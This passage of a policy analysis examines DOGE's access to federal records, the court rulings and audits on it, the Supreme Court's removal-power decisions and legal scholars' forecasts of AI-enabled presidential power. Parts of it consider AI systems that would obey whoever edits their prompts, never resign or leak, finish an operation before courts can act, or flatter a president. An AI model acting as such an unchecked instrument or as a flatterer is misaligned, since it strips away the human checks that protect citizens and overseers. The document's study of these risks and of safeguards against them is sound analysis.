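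DOGE's access went much further at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on tens of millions of past, present and would-be federal employees. Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, ruled against OPM provisionally in June 2025, in Cote (2025), *Opinion and Order*, and conclusively on 20 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*, she found that OPM gave 20 DOGE people access to at least 14 systems in the administration's first seven weeks, nearly always with administrator permissions, while its own career database administrators temporarily lost theirs. She also found that OPM did this mostly because DOGE might need the data for a later project, and held that it broke the Privacy Act.

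OPM searched its logs in May and June 2026 and found no sign that DOGE staff had copied the plaintiffs' personal information out of its systems. OPM lost the case and conducted this review itself, but no court has contradicted the finding. Judge Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. The workers who sued want her to order the deletion of any data that did leave OPM's systems, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*.

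Much less is certain about DOGE's access to tax records. In *DOGE threat*, an article from March 2025, Stanger counted at least seven sensitive databases that DOGE had reached, including some at the Internal Revenue Service. Bennett reports in *From help to harm* that the Department of Homeland Security, which is separate from DOGE, got access to tax data on 7 April 2025. GAO is still auditing DOGE's access to the rest of the Treasury, including the Internal Revenue Service.

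GAO learned less from six other agencies when it asked what their DOGE teams could see. Four reported access to more than 23 systems in total but gave too little information for auditors to establish how much the teams could do in them. The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration didn't answer questions about systems. According to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*, three agencies cited lawsuits or the nature of the information, and the chief lawyer of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration denied that GAO could audit it at the request of a committee's senior opposition member. GAO rejected all of these arguments. The missing records don't establish that DOGE misused data at these agencies, but the executive's ability to refuse to answer Congress's auditor for 18 months is a weakness in the system of checks.

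The table sorts these claims by how well anyone has established them.

| Records | What DOGE staff could do | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury payments | View and copy data in three systems; watch staff use others | Two audits; no sign of altered data |
| Federal personnel | Enter at least 14 systems, mostly as administrators | Court ruling |
| Social Security | Search records on named people; share data through an outside server | Government admission; content of the shared data unknown |
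| Four other agencies | Enter more than 23 systems | Agencies' own reports; level of access unknown |
| Tax | Unclear | Press reports and commentary; audit under way |
| National Labor Relations Board | Allegedly take out data in March 2025 | Whistleblower's claim |

GAO's audit of the labor board doesn't conflict with a whistleblower's allegation about the board, because the two cover different periods. GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff had entered the board's systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025. According to Bennett, the whistleblower noticed unusual amounts of data leaving the network in early March.

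### The Social Security case

The lawsuit over Social Security records, *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*, has gone on since February 2025. In the latest ruling, on 26 June 2026, Judge Hollander (2026) refused to withdraw or suspend her April order, which lets the plaintiffs collect evidence on whether DOGE disobeyed her (Dreid 2026, *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*).

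DOGE staff asked the Social Security Administration for extraordinary access to its systems, including records that identify individuals, according to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland. Career officials resisted and then resigned, the court says, and a new acting head granted the access. The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration* (2026) excerpts the court's account. Three organisations with a combined seven million members sued. They argued that giving DOGE the records was illegal in itself, and at first didn't allege that it had misused or leaked anything.

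On 20 March 2025 Judge Hollander issued a temporary restraining order that barred DOGE staff from the Social Security Administration's data and required them to delete any personal information they held, according to Law&Crime's *Unions notch discovery win in DOGE case*. Four days later the agency's acting commissioner declared that it had revoked their access to personal information. TRT World's *US court limits Musk's DOGE access to critical data* reports that one of her 2025 orders allowed DOGE only redacted or anonymised records, and only for staff who had passed background checks and completed training. On 30 April the full Fourth Circuit refused to suspend her preliminary injunction. Judge Robert King wrote that DOGE had received more access than nearly all the agency's own employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions*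 (2025).

The Supreme Court then suspended the injunction on 6 June, which let DOGE use the records again while the appeal continued. The order was unsigned and gave no reasons, and the three liberal justices dissented, according to TRT World's *US Supreme Court allows DOGE to access broad Social Security data*.

In August 2025 Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that DOGE had copied Social Security data, including personal information, to a cloud environment without government security protections or independent oversight (Whistleblower Network News, *DOJ Court Filing Validates Social Security Whistleblower's Claims*). His job put him in a good position to know, but this was still only an allegation.

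On 16 January 2026 the Justice Department filed a "Notice of Corrections to the Record". Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, sent it on to the appeals court. The government admitted that:

- On 3 March 2025 a DOGE team member emailed Homeland Security an encrypted file that probably held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. He copied in a senior DOGE adviser from outside the agency, who may or may not have had the password.
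- From 7 to 17 March team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service the agency had not approved for its records. It cannot tell what they shared or whether the data is still there.
- On the morning of 24 March, four days after the restraining order, one member was still searching a master file of Social Security records.
- On the same day a member sent a signed "Voter Data Agreement" to a political advocacy group that wanted to find voter fraud and overturn election results in some states.
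- After the restraining order, the agency twice gave a member new access to personal data. It says one of them never used it, and it doesn't know about the other.

The voter agreement is the most serious item for anyone studying power concentration, and the easiest to exaggerate. Emails suggest that the group may have wanted team members to match Social Security data to voter rolls. The agency has found no evidence that team members gave the group any data, or that employees outside the DOGE team knew about the agreement. The agency took eight months to discover the agreement, in November 2025, which shows how long a few employees can act without their agency knowing. It then referred two DOGE employees to the office that investigates political activity by federal employees. The agreement is some evidence of those two employees' motives, but very little evidence of the president's.

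Government lawyers said the agency had believed its earlier statements when it made them, and that most were still accurate. In his newsletter post *Bonus 203*, the law professor Vladeck counts six material misrepresentations, five in agency declarations and one in a Justice Department brief. The corrections partly support Borges, who had named Cloudflare in his complaint, as noted in a press report on the Office of Rep. Larson's page *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data*. But the lawyers mentioned neither him nor a copy of the agency's records in an unprotected cloud. In March 2026 the plaintiffs told Hollander of another whistleblower, whose claim that a former DOGE member took Social Security data to a new job is also unproven.

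The Fourth Circuit nevertheless lifted the injunction on 10 April 2026. Judge Toby Heytens accepted that the access could harm people even if DOGE never misused the data, much as going through someone's wallet does. But he held that the plaintiffs hadn't shown they needed emergency protection, because damages or a later order might remedy the harm. He added that the Supreme Court had already suspended the injunction, so it wasn't protecting anyone. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026) notes that the court relied on the evidence from before the corrections. The majority called the new admissions "alarming" but left them for Hollander to consider. King and five colleagues would have kept the injunction. King described the DOGE team as "rogue actors" whose activities were hidden from the agency.

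The government won that appeal without any ruling that the access was lawful. It has also won other cases, so the judgment against OPM does not show that DOGE's access was unlawful everywhere. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions' Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge in Washington dismissed a challenge over Treasury payment data because the plaintiffs hadn't identified a "final agency action", the kind of decision that the relevant law lets people contest. In a separate case, a Fourth Circuit panel came closer to the substance, holding that a lower court had been wrong to find the plaintiffs likely to win on every issue, according to Mealey's *Mandate Issued In Unions' DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026).

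### What was left of DOGE in 2026

Elon Musk, who had led DOGE, left the government on 30 May 2025. DOGE's temporary organisation expired on 4 July 2026, the date Trump set when he created it. The U.S. DOGE Service, the renamed US Digital Service, has no end date, and GAO thinks its staff and the agency teams could continue the work. Cote agreed, ruling that the expiry had made a repeat of the OPM episode less likely but still possible.

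The end of DOGE matters less than it seems for who might concentrate power. In September 2026, the Treasury bureau still hadn't carried out any of GAO's six recommendations. The March 2025 order on information silos applies to agencies generally, and Homeland Security has the most consequential known pool of combined data.

### What pooled data adds

Governments have long held a great deal of information about their citizens, but it has been divided among separate agencies. The tax service has records of people's incomes and the charities they claim deductions for. Social Security has their birth dates and may have records of their disabilities. Other agencies have records of who gets a grant, a student loan or a federal salary. An official who links these records by Social Security number can look up all of one person's records or list everyone who matches a description. This kind of matching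 doesn't require AI, which helps more with records that computers could not easily sort before, such as letters, case notes and emails.

Early in Trump's second term, the administration added Social Security data and other agencies' records to Homeland Security's SAVE system so that states could check voters on a large scale. SAVE was already used to check whether people's citizenship status entitled them to public benefits, and election officials could also use it to look for noncitizens on voter rolls. On 22 June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the expansion violated privacy law and ordered officials to stop using the expanded system (Sneed 2026, *Judge says Trump can't use Social Security data for voter roll purges*). The judge found that officials knew this was a violation but went ahead because they were hurrying to comply with an executive order on elections.

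The administration says it wants to find foreigners on the voter rolls, which is a legitimate goal. The plaintiffs objected that SAVE can be out of date or wrong and could identify citizens as noncitizens. If a hypothetical check of 150 million voters wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would put the registrations of 150,000 citizens at risk. Someone could turn such errors into an electoral advantage by choosing which states to check hardest, although Sneed's report contains no finding that anyone did so. SAVE is still better evidence about the US executive than the voter agreement at Social Security, because it was an official programme that followed from a president's order.

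Pooled data could also help a government find its opponents, because officials could make a fair guess at people's loyalties from their donations, union membership, past employers and public grants. In April 2025 Reuters reported that administration officials had told some government employees that DOGE was using AI to search at least one agency's communications for hostility to Trump. *100 Days of DOGE* (Larkin, 2025) relays that report and another that organisations working with the Environmental Protection Agency had warned staff that an AI tool was monitoring their meetings and calls with the agency. The agency said that it was looking into AI to improve its work but denied using it for personnel decisions with DOGE. The Reuters claim still rests on press reporting, but if it is right, it describes the closest anyone came in 2025 to using AI against internal dissent.

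Forethought expected cheap AI labour to make selective enforcement easier. With linked records, an official could start with a list of names and look for a small mistake on each person's tax returns or benefit forms. Each case might be sound, which would make the bias hard to prove in court. Larkin also cites a CNN report that DOGE was building a database from tax, Social Security and health records to speed up deportations. It would include people whose only violation was civil, widening enforcement against a group the government openly targets. The audits and rulings on DOGE contain no case in which officials used pooled data to single out and prosecute a political opponent.

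In his *Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier said that "data is power" and that DOGE had made federal data easier to steal by combining it and bypassing security measures. The US executive may therefore not be the only one to gain, since a foreign government that broke into one pooled database would learn much more than it could from any of the separate ones.

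### What DOGE used AI for

Larkin's survey covers the period up to May 2025, when DOGE was most active. Officials have confirmed two of the uses it describes. The General Services Administration, which manages government buildings and purchasing, gave 1,500 employees a chatbot called GSAi. The chatbot had been in development for 18 months, so the project began under President Joe Biden. The Army used a tool called CamoGPT to search its records for references to diversity programmes.

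The Washington Post reported that DOGE had fed sensitive data from the Department of Education into AI software to review the department's programmes and spending. NBC's sources said that a language model was processing employees' emailed lists of what they had done that week to determine whose work was essential. Musk denied this and said the emails were meant only to check whether employees "had a pulse". Wired reported that DOGE was editing AutoRIF, a program for planning mass dismissals. The Defense Department wrote AutoRIF more than 20 years ago, so it is AI only in a loose sense.

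These tools searched, summarised and sorted text, or helped people draw up lists. People still had to decide what to do with the results and act on them. None of the tools in Larkin's survey could have run a benefits office or an investigation by itself. An unnamed official told the Post that the ultimate goal was to replace "the human workforce with machines", but in the spring of 2025 that was still an ambition. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the limits of those tools are a poor guide to what a president could do with AI in a few years.

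### Stanger's argument about one company

Allison Stanger, a professor at Middlebury College, worried in March 2025 about a different beneficiary, the AI company Musk owned while he advised the president. Federal data would be valuable to that company because no rival could get it. A model trained on such records might predict how people behave, or what the government will do, better than any competitor's. Her central claim, in the Berkman Klein Center's *DOGE threat* (2025), is that giving so much data to a private body with a political agenda is "a profound challenge to the republic".

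The White House press secretary said that nobody was training Musk's models on the data DOGE had collected. Stanger replied that some DOGE staff also held positions at one or more of Musk's companies, a point repeated in Gizmodo's *How Government Data Would Give an AI Company Extraordinary Power*. These positions gave them a way to pass on data, but aren't evidence that they did. Data could also have leaked by accident, because many AI systems add what users enter to their training data, as the privacy lawyer Calli Schroeder points out in GZERO Media's *Elon Musk's government takeover is powered by AI*.

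Schneier went further in his testimony, claiming that DOGE employees had taken data out of agencies partly to train AI. Audits have not confirmed this so far. GAO traced one improper transfer from the Treasury payment bureau to another agency's DOGE team, and OPM says its logs contain no sign of exported records. But nobody knows what passed through Cloudflare, and several agencies refused to cooperate with auditors, so his claim hasn't been disproved either. The record supports Stanger's view that the arrangement was dangerous, but not the claim that Musk's company got the data.

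Even if it had, it would first raise company leaders, and Musk in particular, in a ranking of potential power grabbers. Stanger's argument is about those leaders, not the president, though people sometimes cite it together with fears about the presidency as one case against DOGE.

### Civil servants as a check

*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, by Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, made the most direct argument linking DOGE to the US executive. It was published on 10 February 2025, three weeks after the inauguration and two months before Forethought's report. Schneier and Sanders start from the fact that a president's order often changes nothing until public servants change what they do. There are many public servants, and career staff usually outlast the president. Laws leave room for interpretation, and as long as humans do the work, thousands of them share that discretion.

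If AI replaced civil servants, whoever controlled its instructions would hold all the discretion those workers have now. A president could redirect a welfare programme to favour one group by editing a prompt, or tell the systems that police companies to ignore a friendly firm. Congress could pass a law to prevent this, but the same systems would interpret the law. Schneier and Sanders suggest that Trump's purge of the civil service might be the last time a president needs to replace people to control the government. Forethought also describes a loyal AI workforce, but Schneier and Sanders openly base their argument on current events. So DOGE made some writers worry more about the US executive in early 2025. But Schneier and Sanders didn't rank it against China or anyone else, and they refer to future presidents as well as Trump.

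A serious objection is that voters elect a president to change what the government does, so officials who slow down lawful policies are thwarting the voters. Supporters of the unitary executive theory would say that the president is entitled to control those officials anyway. Schneier and Sanders partly accept the objection. They grant that AI could help a new government carry out its voters' wishes quickly, and they recommend gradual adoption under public oversight.

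The officials who refused to give DOGE access to Social Security data couldn't stop it from getting access, because the administration found someone else who would grant it. But their refusal took time to get around, and their resignations made the dispute public. Later Borges, another official, told outsiders what he believed DOGE had done. An AI system managing the same records might have granted the request at once, and it wouldn't have resigned. Automation would therefore remove a real check, though one weaker than a veto.

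DOGE may not have brought that automation any closer. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that DOGE made it harder for agencies to adopt AI. The federal workforce shrank by about 250,000. Many of the AI specialists who had joined after Biden's 2023 hiring drive were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss, and the government closed 18F, a small digital agency. DOGE's conduct also made agencies warier of sharing data. The report's evidence, interviews with technologists and federal job data, can't show how fast agencies would have adopted AI without DOGE. It claims only that DOGE "may have" slowed them down.

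If Brookings is right, the administration weakened the civil service in 2025 mainly by cutting staff, which presidents could do before AI existed. Brookings also thinks some of the remaining staff may have delayed or quietly blocked AI projects because DOGE presented AI as a way to cut jobs. Most were probably trying to protect their jobs rather than the constitution, but a president who wanted to replace them with obedient AI would still have needed their help to install it.

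## What did wider claims of presidential power add to the case?

Until AI can do officials' jobs, a president has to get obedience from people, and his main tool is the power to dismiss them. In 2025 Trump claimed much more of that power than federal statutes gave him, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed with most of the claim. It rejected some of his other claims, including that he could set tariffs by declaring an emergency. The president now has firmer control of the executive branch, but the Court has not given him a general right to use Congress's powers. Several legal scholars argue that AI could make this control far more effective than ever. If they are right, the US executive belongs higher in a ranking, whoever is president.

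### The theory and the claims

Unitary executive theory starts from Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one president. Its supporters infer that anyone who carries out federal law is using the president's power, so he must be able to direct them and dismiss those who refuse. The theory is about control within the executive branch. Taxing and spending belong to Congress, so Trump needed other legal arguments for his claims in those areas.

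| Claim | Who lost independence or power | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing commissioners without cause | Independent agencies | Supreme Court allowed it at one agency, and probably at dozens |
| Dismissing a Federal Reserve governor | The central bank | She stays while her case continues |
| White House review of independent agencies' rules | Independent agencies | In effect |
| Fewer job protections for civil servants | Career staff | New rule covers tens of thousands of posts |
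| Withholding appropriated money | Congress | Supreme Court allowed it temporarily in one case |
| Tariffs under emergency powers | Congress | Supreme Court struck them down |

Congress created independent agencies to regulate fields such as trade and broadcasting at some distance from the president. Most have several commissioners from both parties, and many of the statutes let a president dismiss a commissioner only for a cause such as neglect of duty. Trump has dismissed dozens of officials with this protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), and members of at least eight agencies sued. The administration argued that the protections were unconstitutional. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a campaign to replace perceived liberals with loyalists. Both accounts could be true,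 since a president can sincerely believe a legal theory and also want the power it gives him.

In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the main case about the commissioners, Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out two other ways presidents gain control. For decades, a White House office has reviewed the most economically important rules that ordinary agencies propose, and Trump's order of 18 February 2025 extended this review to many independent agencies. The order also made the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on executive branch employees. This could matter a great deal for AI, because engineers who build a system to obey the law must decide whose interpretation it should follow, and under this order the answer inside the executive branch is the president's.

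The other way is to change which civil servants have job protection. The law makes it hard to dismiss rank-and-file staff but exempts people in confidential posts that involve making or advocating policy. A rule issued in 2026 added "tens of thousands" of posts to the exempt group, in both ordinary and independent agencies. The argument for the rule is that people who shape policy should answer to the elected president. But career officials who resist an improper request, as some at Social Security did when DOGE wanted the agency's data, take a bigger risk if the White House can easily dismiss them.

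Trump also withheld money that Congress had appropriated. Under a 1974 law, a president may ask Congress to cancel spending and can hold back the money for 45 days while it decides. In late August 2025 Trump asked it to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid that would expire at the end of the fiscal year, before the 45 days were over. On 26 September the Supreme Court let him withhold about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued. The order was temporary, but it could decide what happened to the money, which was due to expire four days later.

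### What the Supreme Court allowed and refused

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces about 80 statutes on competition and consumer protection. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, on the grounds that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He didn't accuse them of neglect or misconduct. A 1935 Supreme Court ruling, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal without cause, so a district court ordered Slaughter's return and an appeals court refused to suspend the order. The Supreme Court suspended it, and on 29 June 2026 it ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 case.

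Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the framers chose a single president so that people would know whom to blame for bad government. In his view, letting the president dismiss commissioners makes power more accountable, because if they enforce the law without answering to him, voters cannot hold anyone they elected responsible. Roberts recalled that when some delegates in 1787 feared a single executive would become a monarch, others replied that one accountable person was the best protection against monarchy. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress and presidents had built agencies of this kind for 140 years, and that the majority was giving the president a power "unknown even to the English Crown".

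Gorsuch's opinion is more useful for judging the danger, because he agreed with the result and still found it worrying. Congress gave these agencies broad powers to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it thought the president wouldn't control them, and now he does. Gorsuch imagines a business that has fallen out of favour with the White House. If it survived an investigation by the broadcasting regulator, the FTC could ban one of its trade practices, another agency could bring it before an in-house tribunal, and the financial regulator could announce a new crime and prosecute it. Before *Slaughter*, the heads of several agencies would have had to cooperate voluntarily. The ruling makes selective enforcement easier to coordinate, and Forethought expected AI to make it take less effort.

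Congress could take some of these powers back, but a president could veto the law. Gorsuch calls this a ratchet, because Congress can give away a power by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both houses to recover it. He thinks Congress's main remaining tool is its control over spending, though the foreign aid case suggests that this tool is weaker than it looks. The Senate can still refuse to confirm nominees, and enough refusals would stop the work of an agency that needs a minimum number of members to act, such as the National Transportation Safety Board.

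The Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office, which she denies. No president had dismissed a governor in the bank's 111 years. In *Trump v. Cook*, also released on 29 June 2026, five justices let her keep her job while she fights the dismissal. They held that she was entitled to notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it, and that courts can review a president's reasons. They also upheld the governors' legal protection from dismissal, citing a tradition of independent national banks that goes back to the country's founding.

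The ruling doesn't settle whether Trump can eventually remove Cook. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Federal Reserve is so far the only exception to the rule in *Slaughter*. The exception is important for the economy but much less so for AI-enabled power concentration, because the governors, who set interest rates and supervise banks, control no soldiers, police or personal records of the kind DOGE sought.

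Trump lost the tariff case. In 2025 he declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to impose tariffs, including a baseline of 10% on imports from all trading partners and rates of up to 145% on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act gives a president no authority to impose tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) reports. The vote was again six to three, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joining Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*.

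Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett sided with Trump on the commissioners' dismissals and against him on the tariffs. They seem willing to give a president control of the executive branch but not the power to tax without Congress. So the courts did check Trump in 2025 and 2026, but slowly. Importers paid the tariffs for most of a year before the ruling, and Slaughter spent most of the 15 months after her dismissal out of office.

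### Five ways AI could strengthen a president

In his October lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2025) described five mechanisms by which AI could concentrate power in the White House. The first four increase what a president can do, and the last increases his control over the people who carry it out. He thinks today's AI, or the AI of the next few years, is enough for all five, whereas Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought mostly had far more capable systems in mind. Only two of Rozenshtein's mechanisms, emergency powers and command of the bureaucracy, draw directly on something the US executive did in 2025.

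He starts with emergency powers, some of which come from the Constitution and others from statutes. More than 40 national emergencies are now in effect, and courts usually defer to a president who invokes one. He argues that these powers have been limited in practice because wars and crises end. AI could change that by letting foreign states cheaply and constantly attack power grids and banks. A president might respond to one attack by monitoring network traffic and screening financial transactions, then leave the system running for the next. The president's AI systems might even decide what counts as an emergency.

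This mechanism combines a forecast with an event, Trump's tariffs. Four months after the lecture, the Supreme Court struck the tariffs down. Rozenshtein had acknowledged that courts sometimes refuse to defer, but his main current example of emergency power became an example of a successful check on it. The forecast holds up better, because the Court ruled on what the 1977 Act lets a president do in an emergency, and screening transactions after a foreign cyberattack is much closer to the Act's purpose than taxing imports.

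Rozenshtein's point about automated enforcement is a forecast. Agencies have never had enough staff to punish every offence, so officials choose which cases to pursue. Congress set harsh penalties because it expected officials to ignore most minor violations. Rozenshtein imagines a Department of Homeland Security system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and sends immigration officers orders to act against each of them. A president could defend this as his constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Part of the technology exists. Clearview AI, which serves federal and state police, has more than 60 billion images for facial recognition. But Rozenshtein cites no case from 2025 in which the government enforced a law this way.

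It's also unclear how much complete enforcement would help a president against his rivals. Rozenshtein grants that it could be fairer and more accurate than human judgement, and a system that caught every tax error would catch the president's donors too. Selective enforcement threatens opponents more. Complete enforcement helps a president mainly if he can choose which laws to automate or offer his supporters pardons.

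Rozenshtein also forecasts control of information, citing evidence from China. Documents leaked in August 2025 described a propaganda system, built by the company GoLaxy, that monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies. He imagines an American version during a presidential scandal in 2027. A parent in Ohio who worries about safety reads that the investigation threatens police funding, while a neighbour who cares about civil liberties reads that it is a partisan witch hunt. The First Amendment restricts what the government can do to other people's speech but does not limit how much the government itself can say.

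That legal argument covers only part of his scenario, in which the imagined president also persuades social media companies to show fewer posts about congressional hearings and court rulings. In 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech, but officials might still try. Gorsuch mentions a case from September 2025 in which the chairman of the broadcasting regulator objected to a late-night host's remarks and suggested there would be more work for his agency if companies didn't act. This case is better evidence about the US executive than GoLaxy is, although it involved a regulator's threat and no AI.

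Rozenshtein applies law professor Ashley Deeks's idea of a "double black box" to national security. Even an AI system's designers can't fully explain why it makes a particular decision, and secrecy laws keep outsiders from examining it. The speed of AI systems makes this worse. In his example, a foreign AI probes the electricity grid at 3:47 a.m. An American military system detects it, chooses a counterattack and disables foreign air defences within three minutes. The president finds out over breakfast, and congressional leaders find out later from CNN.

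This too is a forecast, though the Pentagon's AI contracts of July 2025 show that it wants such tools. Rozenshtein's example supports a different conclusion from the one he draws. The president in it had no part in the attack, so power passed to the machine from her as well as from Congress. The example would show power concentrating in the presidency only if she had set the system's rules beforehand and could hide them from everyone else.

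The last mechanism, command of the bureaucracy, is the most important for a ranking. In 1952 President Harry Truman predicted that when his successor, General Dwight Eisenhower, gave orders from the Oval Office, "nothing will happen". One person can't supervise nearly three million employees, whatever the constitution allows. Rozenshtein thinks AI could. Developers would train a model on a president's speeches, orders and posts, and officials would check memos and decisions against it. The model, which he calls TrumpGPT, would produce answers about wetlands permits and organic food labels even if the president had never thought about them. Staff would occasionally show the president a sample of its decisions and correct the model when he disagreed.

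Along with his forecast, Rozenshtein gives what he calls a real example. In January 2025 the administration sent federal employees an email with the subject "Fork in the Road", offering them a way to resign. He told his audience that DOGE used Llama 2, a Meta AI model, to sort the replies. He also said AI had reviewed employees' weekly work reports, which Musk had denied. He reasons that such software could also look for signs of disloyalty. Six weeks later he was more cautious, saying that he was relying on press reports, didn't know how far DOGE had got, and thought the organisation was largely a shambles. The episode shows that officials were interested in such tools, but it doesn't establish that any president gained control through them.

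### Would it work, and would it be bad?

Rozenshtein made those remarks to the law professor Jack Goldsmith, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on 8 December 2025, the day the Supreme Court heard *Slaughter*. He told Goldsmith that even a complete victory for the president would have limited practical effect, because he could dismiss agency heads and still not know what everyone below them was doing. He described an "oracle" that bureaucrats would have to consult before adopting a policy. It could have more effect on individual decisions about benefits, taxes or immigration, which he guessed make up 99% of the executive branch's work by volume. He said a government could already have a model score every asylum application, and tune it to refuse nearly everyone under Trump or accept nearly everyone under a left-wing president.

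Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn what a president wants. On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a suspected drug-smuggling boat and then struck it a second time. Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have wanted it as long as it didn't cause him trouble. If a scholar of the presidency and the president disagree about what the president wanted, a developer will struggle to decide which answer is correct. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and that such a model would help least with prominent decisions like this one. He expects it to do better on obscure questions that no political appointee is paying attention to now.

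Goldsmith also raised practical problems. He said that officials learn things from arguing with each other that nobody could find in a president's speeches, and that AI systems may not do what their users intend. He was "very skeptical" that the US government could build anything like this within three to five years. Rozenshtein answered most of these points by saying that the oracle needn't be perfect if it follows a president's wishes better than human staff do. He also scaled back his claim, saying that for people who study the presidency, an executive that is 10% more powerful is already a very big change.

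That concession makes the argument much easier to believe but less relevant to rankings of power grabs. A president who is 10% more powerful still faces elections, courts and Congress, so he is far from an AI-enabled concentration of power. Rozenshtein shows how a president could move in that direction, but not that he would get there.

Goldsmith also asked why any of this would be bad, since voters elect the president and not the bureaucracy. Schneier and Sanders had partly granted this point. Goldsmith noted that presidents since Thomas Jefferson have tried to impose their policies on officials, and he didn't see why anyone should call the result a dictatorship if the AI obeyed the law. Rozenshtein thinks AI could make public services faster and less biased. But nobody yet knows how to build a system that reliably follows the law, and he doubts that Congress would require one. He also thinks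 a balance between the president, Congress and career officials may represent the public's wishes better than one election does. Readers who accept Roberts's account of accountability will weigh this differently, and evidence about AI won't settle that disagreement.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, disagrees with Rozenshtein. A US Army lawyer, he argues that a president would gain more from a single model in the Oval Office that sends information up to him than from many copies of a model that send his opinions down. Separate AI agents, perhaps one for each cabinet department, would draw on secret and public data and report through one interface. He imagines President John F. Kennedy consulting such a model during the Cuban missile crisis, after hearing from his advisers. DiNapoli considers the model inevitable because chief executives and military officers already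 use AI to help with decisions, and a president won't want to know less than they do.

Few laws would restrict such a model. Most limits on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli says a president need not follow. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance, and Congress could require the White House to keep records of the president's questions and the model's answers. DiNapoli also wonders whether a president who simply followed the model's recommendations would be giving away a duty that the Constitution assigns to him alone. A model that flatters its user could also leave the president in an echo chamber.

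A model like this would improve a president's knowledge, but he would still need people to carry out his orders. Even with better advice, Kennedy would have needed naval officers for his blockade. The two designs would be much more dangerous together, because DiNapoli's model could show a president where officials were resisting him and Rozenshtein's could make the decision without them.

Rozenshtein returned to the subject with two colleagues from LawAI in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter 2026). They propose a research agenda and concede that AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works, but they expect it to reach the federal workforce "in this administration or a future one". None of them opposes this, and some would like the government to use AI widely.

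Human officials have a selfish reason to refuse to break the law for a president, because they may face prosecution under the next one. An AI system has no such fear. People also leak secrets that a government would design its AI to keep. The public learned about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because somebody reported it. AI could also finish a large operation before a judge had time to stop it, leaving the victims to sue for damages afterwards. If the operation were a cyberattack on a rival politician, the victim might never be able to prove who was responsible.

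O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether developers could build systems that automatically obey court orders or report abuses to Congress. Rozenshtein had suggested in his lecture an independent inspector general for AI, with technical staff and access to secret systems. But Trump has dismissed inspectors general, and after *Slaughter* it is doubtful whether Congress could protect a new one with real power from dismissal. Rules built into the software might last longer than a protected official, but only if the president couldn't order someone to change them.

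### The office and the person who holds it

These lawyers mostly write about "the president" and often invite readers to imagine one they dislike. Supporters of the *Slaughter* ruling also discuss presidents in general. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, stresses that the power belongs to "any president". Trump, whose successors will have the same power, welcomed the ruling as "greatly increasing Presidential Power at a time when it is most needed", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*.

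In a ranking, a president's means and opportunity therefore come largely from the office, while his motive is his own. *Slaughter* gives every future president more opportunity, because fewer officials can refuse him and keep their jobs. Trump's dismissals and tariffs may be evidence of his motives, but they reveal almost nothing about the motives of whoever takes office in January 2029. A ranking that covers the next two years should give his conduct a lot of weight, while one that covers 20 years should give more weight to the rules.

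Permanent rules matter because several presidents will get to use them. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that one president in ten would use AI and these powers to entrench himself if he could. If presidents' motives are independent, the chance that at least one of the next five would try is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Someone ranking these threats who looks only at the current president will miss most of this risk if they trust him, and may overstate how much of it will end with his term if they don't.

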